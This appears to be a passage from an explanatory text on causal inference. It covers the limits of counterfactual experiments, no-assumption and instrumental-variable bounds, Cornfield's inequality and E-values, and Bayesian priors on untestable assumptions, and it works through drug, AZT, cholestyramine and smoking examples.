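Raghavan and Bareinboim derive the limits of their method from the physical constraint that an individual can go through each causal mechanism at most once. Giving a patient an antidote and starting again doesn't get around this constraint, because the patient may have developed a tolerance to the drug. They therefore treat the second attempt as an experiment on a new individual.

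Their criterion therefore starts with a list of the outcomes of interest, everything that helps to produce them, and the interventions that affect each item. If the same variable appears twice under different interventions, no experiment can sample the joint distribution. Otherwise an experiment can, provided the experimenter can control each mechanism's input separately.

Suppose a drug changes the level of an enzyme that affects both weight and sleep. No experiment can show how a person's weight with the drug relates to the same person's sleep without it, because the enzyme would have to be at two levels at once. If the drug affected weight and sleep by separate routes, an experimenter might be able to activate one route and not the other.

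The probability of necessity and sufficiency fails the test for every graph because it involves both Y_1 and Y_0, which are the same variable under two interventions. The family's question also fails because it combines the outcome that occurred with the outcome under the other treatment. Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference is therefore one consequence of a more general constraint.

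The constraint does not apply to a simulator whose random inputs can be held fixed. For example, *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) compares predictions of where a boat would have gone on another heading with where the simulated boat goes on that heading in the same hidden current.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) examine whether knowing the causal graph could make up for what experiments cannot sample. They prove that if every combination of values has a positive probability, no graph identifies a distribution that fails their criterion, even from all the distributions that pass it. Identifying the share of patients saved therefore requires an assumption about how individuals respond, such as monotonicity.

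Counterfactual data can still narrow the range of possible answers. They would not help the family in the drug example, though, because with two treatments the trial and the records already contain the information that counterfactual data would provide.

### Ranking assumptions by what could refute them

Because experiments can reach part of the counterfactual level, some assumptions at that level are easier to test than others. Yang and Bareinboim rank graphical models by how testable their assumptions are. The same graph can represent weaker or stronger assumptions, depending on the level at which an investigator interprets it. In their example, diet affects both body mass index (BMI) and cholesterol, and nothing else connects the three.

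| Interpretation of the graph | Example of what it assumes | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Among people on the same diet, BMI and cholesterol are independent | Records |
| Experimental | Cholesterol is distributed the same way whether people choose a diet or are assigned it | A randomised trial |
| First intermediate level | The diet people would choose, and their BMI and cholesterol on an assigned diet, are all independent | A trial that records the preferred diet first |
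| Second intermediate level | The same is true of BMI on one diet and cholesterol on another | An experiment that gives the two mechanisms different inputs |
| Fully counterfactual | The pair of BMIs a person would have on two diets is independent of the pair of cholesterol levels | No known experiment |

Each interpretation includes the assumptions of those above it in the table. Yang and Bareinboim recommend the weakest one that can answer the investigator's question. The experimental interpretation is enough for the average effect of a diet. The natural direct effect requires the second intermediate level. The fully counterfactual interpretation would add assumptions that are unnecessary for the answer and that no experiment could refute.

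The ranking describes what is possible in principle, but nobody knows how to make a person's weight respond to one diet while their cholesterol responds to another. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026), which studies decisions that use counterfactual randomisation, therefore requires investigators to state which inputs they can actually control.

Cross-world independence of M_0 and Y_{1,m} belongs to the second intermediate level. Wang and colleagues are right that randomising the treatment cannot test it as long as a single coin toss sets the treatment for both blood pressure and survival. If an experimenter can set the treatment separately for the mechanism behind each, the assumption becomes refutable. It still cannot be verified, because experiments can only confirm independence to within a margin, just as tosses can only confirm to within a margin that a coin is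 fair.

The table omits monotonicity because, as Wang and colleagues note, a causal graph cannot express it. Monotonicity relates the same individual's outcomes with and without treatment, so giving different mechanisms different inputs does not help test it. None of the experiments in the table could distinguish the treatment that reverses every outcome from the harmless one.

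## What can be concluded without verified assumptions

A physician may have to decide today even though no data can confirm an assumption behind the decision. One option is to accept a weaker standard of success, as Lin recommends when a stronger one cannot be met. An investigator can also drop the assumption and report a range of answers, calculate how badly it would have to be violated to overturn the conclusion, or assign the assumption a probability. Each of these approaches still requires assumptions.

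### Bounds from records alone

In the drug example, the records alone place survival between 21.5 and 92.5 percent if everyone takes the drug. The limits if nobody takes it follow in the same way. In the records, 22.7 percent of patients went without the drug and lived, and the 29 percent who took it might all have died without it or all have lived, so survival would be between 22.7 and 51.7 percent. Subtracting gives the limits on the average effect:

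- lowest: 21.5 − 51.7 = −30.2 percentage points
- highest: 92.5 − 22.7 = 69.8 percentage points

The true effect, −15 points, is inside this range. For any treatment and outcome with two values each, the limits are

−P(X = 1, Y = 0) − P(X = 0, Y = 1) ≤ average effect ≤ P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0)

The four probabilities add up to one, so the range is always 100 points wide. Without any records, the effect could be anywhere from −100 to 100 points, so the records rule out half of that range. The left-hand side is never positive and the right-hand side is never negative, so the range always includes zero. The records alone can therefore never show whether a treatment helps or harms on average. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) credits the limits of this range to James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990,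 who found them independently.

The bounds that statisticians call "no-assumption" still require a random sample, a precisely defined treatment, and patients whose outcomes do not depend on one another's treatment. The outcome must also have a lowest and a highest possible value, or the range is infinite.

Further assumptions narrow the range. In a hypothetical study by Robins, 1,400 of 2,000 HIV patients choose to take the drug AZT. In each group 500 patients die, which is 36 percent of those who took AZT and 83 percent of those who did not.

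| Added assumption | Effect of AZT on the risk of death, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −70 to 30 |
| AZT never causes a death | −70 to 0 |
| Those who took AZT would have been at least as likely to die as the others, if all had taken it or none had | −70 to −48 |
| No unmeasured confounding | −48 |

The third assumption is plausible if sicker patients were more likely to choose AZT. Under this assumption, at least 83 percent of the patients who chose AZT would have died without it, and at most 36 percent of the other patients would have died with it, so AZT must be at least as beneficial as it appears in the raw comparison.

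The same assumption would be seriously misleading in the drug example, where physicians gave the drug to patients who were more likely to live. The records are also consistent with physicians having treated the sickest patients, and an analyst who believed this would conclude that the drug raises survival by at least 42 percentage points, when it actually lowers survival by 15.

### Bounds from a trial with imperfect compliance

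Randomisation can narrow the range even when many patients ignore their assignment. In 1997 Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl analysed a trial of cholestyramine, a drug for high cholesterol. *Transparent Parametrizations of Models for Potential Outcomes* (Richardson, Evans and Robins, 2011) gives the counts, treating a fall in cholesterol of at least 28 units as a response.

| | Assigned to placebo | Assigned to cholestyramine |
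|---|---|---|
| Took the drug and responded | 0 | 78 |
| Took the drug and did not respond | 0 | 23 |
| Did not take it and responded | 14 | 12 |
| Did not take it and did not respond | 158 | 52 |
| All | 172 | 165 |

Nobody in the placebo group could get the drug, and 8.1 percent of that group responded, so 8.1 percent of men would respond if nobody took it. In the other group, 47.3 percent took the drug and responded. Another 38.8 percent did not take it, and any number of them might have responded if they had. If everyone took the drug, between 47.3 and 86.1 percent would respond, so the average effect is between 39.2 and 78.0 percentage points. The width of this range equals the share of men in the second group who did not take the drug.

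Pearl concluded that the drug was "guaranteed" to raise the response rate by at least 39.2 percentage points. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues point out that this figure does not account for sampling error. With a rough 95 percent confidence limit, the minimum increase falls to about 30 points, which is still large.

The general method also covers trials in which patients can get the treatment without being assigned to it. Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994), sort people into 16 types by whether they would take the treatment under each assignment and how they would fare with and without it. Many mixtures of these types fit the same trial results. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest and largest average treatment effects that these mixtures allow.

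Their invented example shows that the method does not need monotonicity. A company mails free samples of an antacid to randomly chosen households. Ulcers are more common among people who take the antacid (50 percent, against 26 percent of the others) and among people who receive a sample (81 percent, against 36 percent). Yet the bounds show that the antacid reduces the average risk of ulcers by between 15 and 23 percentage points. The samples discourage some people from taking the antacid and encourage others, and overall use falls from 64 percent without a sample to 31 percent with one. The usual instrumental estimate would therefore be 45/(−33), an impossible reduction of 136 percentage points.

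These bounds assume that the assignment affects the outcome only through the treatment, and the cholestyramine data only just pass a test of this. Men who responded without taking the drug make up 7.3 percent of the drug group. If the assumption is true, their share of the population cannot exceed the share who respond on placebo, which is 8.1 percent in the data. Starting from a prior that treats all possible proportions alike, Richardson, Evans and Robins find a 38 percent probability that the true proportions violate this inequality or a similar one. A violation could arise because Pearl reduced compliance to yes or no, so some men he counted as not taking the drug may have taken part of their dose.

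### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

In the 1950s, studies found that smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested in 1958 that a gene might cause both smoking and cancer. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that the excess risk was too large for such a gene to explain.

Suppose that smoking has no effect on cancer. Let a be the share of smokers who have the gene and b the share of non-smokers, with a greater than b. Let r be the risk of cancer with the gene and s the lower risk without it. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then

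[ar + (1 − a)s] / [br + (1 − b)s]

If only people with the gene get cancer, s is zero and the ratio is a/b. If people without the gene also get cancer, the ratio is smaller, because a larger share of non-smokers lack the gene. The observed ratio can therefore be at most a/b, which is Cornfield's inequality. To explain a ratio of nine, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. That is impossible if 12 percent of non-smokers have the gene, because more than 100 percent of smokers would need to have it. The gene would also have to raise the risk at least ninefold, because smokers' risk cannot exceed r and non-smokers' risk cannot be below s.

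Fisher was partly right. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (2026) describes a finding by Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues that variants on chromosome 15 affect both smoking and, at a given level of smoking, lung cancer. But people with two copies have only 1.7 times the odds of lung cancer that people with none have. Since lung cancer is rare, odds and risks are nearly the same, so these variants alone could inflate the ratio by at most a factor of about 1.7. Smoking would still have to multiply the risk by at least 5.3.

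Cornfield's two requirements can be met separately and still not be enough. If a hidden cause is k times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by m, the ratio it produces is largest when every smoker has it, and is then

km / (k + m − 1)

With k and m both equal to nine, this is only 4.8. In 2017 VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed reporting the E-value, the smallest strength that would explain the observed ratio RR if k and m were equal. Setting k = m in the formula and solving gives

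E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives an example in which a ratio of 3.6 has an E-value of 6.66. The E-value for smoking is 17.5.

Critics object that an E-value means nothing until someone judges what strength of confounding is plausible. The influenza vaccine study illustrates the problem. During the season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of the unvaccinated, which gives an E-value of 3.0 (for a ratio below one, the formula uses the reciprocal). Before the season, when the vaccine could not have prevented influenza deaths, the ratio was 0.39, which gives an E-value of 4.6. Confounding in the same people was therefore already more than strong enough to account for the vaccine's apparent benefit during the season. An analyst who saw only the E-value of 3.0 might have thought confounding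 that strong unlikely.

Cornfield's argument persuaded people because, as *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) puts it, most experts "then and now" have considered a ninefold difference implausible. They based that judgement on what they knew about genes and habits. The inequality only gave the size of the difference they had to judge. The calculation also assumes that confounding is the only problem, so that there are, for example, no errors in recording who smokes.

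Sensitivity analysis and bounds are closely related. In the AZT example, suppose that a hidden factor has the same effect on death with and without AZT. A factor that raises the risk of death by 80 points would explain away the apparent benefit if it were 60 points less common among those who took AZT, since 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If the analyst lets the effect differ with and without AZT and allows the factor to be as strong as possible, the range of answers widens to the no-assumption bounds, −70 to 30. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues therefore recommend asking specialists which strengths are plausible, without letting the data influence the choice.

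### Probabilities for assumptions

Suppose an official considers only two models of the drug records: the original equations, in which the drug lowers survival by 15 points, and the model without effects. The official gives the first a probability of 20 percent and the second 80 percent. Bayes' theorem says how to update these probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the records under the first model / probability of the records under the second)

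Both models give a probability of 0.215 that a patient takes the drug and lives, and they also agree on the probabilities of the other three kinds of patient. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly one for any set of records, so the odds remain one to four. The official expects an average effect of 0.2 × (−15) = −3 points, regardless of how many records come in. A colleague who starts with the opposite probabilities will always expect −12.

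Records can change the probabilities of two models that make the same predictions if a third model predicts something different. If the three start at 10, 40 and 50 percent and the records eliminate the third, the first two rise to 20 and 80 percent, but the second is still four times as probable as the first.

The choice of prior also matters in the cholestyramine trial. Chickering and Pearl (1996), in *A Clinician's Tool for Analyzing Non-compliance*, describe a program that combines trial data with an investigator's prior probabilities for the sizes of different groups of patients. Richardson, Evans and Robins show how sensitive such results can be to the prior. They first gave eight types of patient equal prior weights of 1, then raised the weight to 1.2 for non-compliers who would respond only with the drug and lowered it to 0.8 for non-compliers who would never respond. This small change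 shifts the expected effect by about three percentage points. A larger trial would not remove the shift, because men of these two types never take the drug and so produce identical data.

They recommend separating what the data determine from what they leave open. For cholestyramine, the average effect in percentage points is

39.2 + 38.8 × (share of non-compliers who would respond to the drug)

Readers can then supply their own estimate of the unknown share.

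Kim and colleagues instead put a single prior probability, π, on four assumptions together: no unmeasured confounding, a well-defined treatment that affects only the person who gets it, an observed outcome equal to the potential outcome under the treatment received, and some chance of each treatment for every kind of person. The probability distribution for the average effect is then

π × (the usual result, if all four are true) + (1 − π) × (a broad distribution, if any is false)

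The data affect only the first part. Kim and colleagues also report π_min, the smallest π for which zero falls outside the most probable 95 percent of values.

In simulated data with a hidden confounder and a true effect of 2.5, intervals calculated with π set to 1 became narrower in larger samples, but with strong confounding they almost never contained the true effect. Intervals calculated at π_min were wider and contained it much more often.

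They then examined whether long-term air pollution raised COVID-19 mortality in about 3,100 American counties. They found a positive effect when they ignored similarities between neighbouring counties, with a π_min of 0.95, or 0.93 after a further adjustment for how exposure arose. When they allowed for those similarities, the intervals included zero even with π equal to 1. The values of π that best reproduced this more cautious result were 0.41 and 0.56, so allowing for the similarities weakened the conclusion about as much as halving one's confidence in the assumptions.

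A high π_min is less informative than it looks. In the simulations, the broad distribution was symmetric and peaked at zero. If the usual result also has a single peak, a 95 percent set that excludes zero must lie on one side of zero, and so contains at most half of the broad distribution. That requires π + (1 − π)/2 to be at least 0.95, so π_min cannot be below 0.90 however strong the data are. The average π_min in the simulations was close to 0.90. An investigator who is only 85 percent sure of the assumptions could never exclude zero with this version of the method.

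### Where support for an assumption can come from

Judging whether a hidden gene could be nine times as common among smokers, or whether π should be 0.5 or 0.95, requires knowledge from outside the data set. The most useful knowledge is often how people came to be treated. If a coin toss decided who was treated, treatment did not depend on prognosis. If a hospital treated everyone who arrived before its supply ran out, an investigator can ask whether early arrivals were healthier, which is easier to answer than what influenced each physician's decisions.

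Knowing how a treatment works can also narrow the bounds. Cholestyramine binds bile acids in the gut, which makes the liver use up cholesterol to replace them. This is a reason to assume that the drug never prevents a response that would have occurred without it. Under this assumption, the 7.3 percent who responded without taking the drug would also have responded with it, which raises the lower bound on the average effect from 39.2 to 46.5 percentage points.

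Past results can also support an assumption. If 18 of 20 earlier studies with the same design agreed with later trials, an investigator has some reason to trust the next study, provided it resembles the others. Monotonicity rarely has such a record, because even after a thousand trials of other drugs, investigators usually could not tell how many patients each drug had killed who would otherwise have lived.

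One objection is that all this knowledge is itself causal. People learned how coins behave and how cholestyramine works from earlier observations and experiments, which needed assumptions of their own. If causal conclusions always require causal premises, as Cartwright argued, it is hard to see how anyone could have reached the first one.

The best reply is that the chain of assumptions can lead to ones that are much harder to doubt. Almost everyone accepts that coin tosses are unrelated to patients' prognosis, while few would accept the same about physicians' choices without argument. If coin tosses depended on patients' health, researchers would keep finding that one group in a trial was older or sicker before treatment began. People can also start learning about causes by acting. A child who flicks a light switch at arbitrary times assumes only that nothing else both prompts the flick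 and turns on the light. Each further flick makes such a coincidence harder to believe. This does not limit the chance of error, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that ordinary predictions also rest on assumptions that cannot all be justified in advance.

This reply is more convincing for the effects of policies than for claims about individuals. A trial can expose a mistake about whether a drug raises survival, but usually not a mistake about how many patients the drug saves and how many it kills. The only support for a claim about those numbers may be a theory of how the drug works. Physicians can still report the bounds that hold without the theory, so a patient who doubts the theory can see how much of the answer depends on it.
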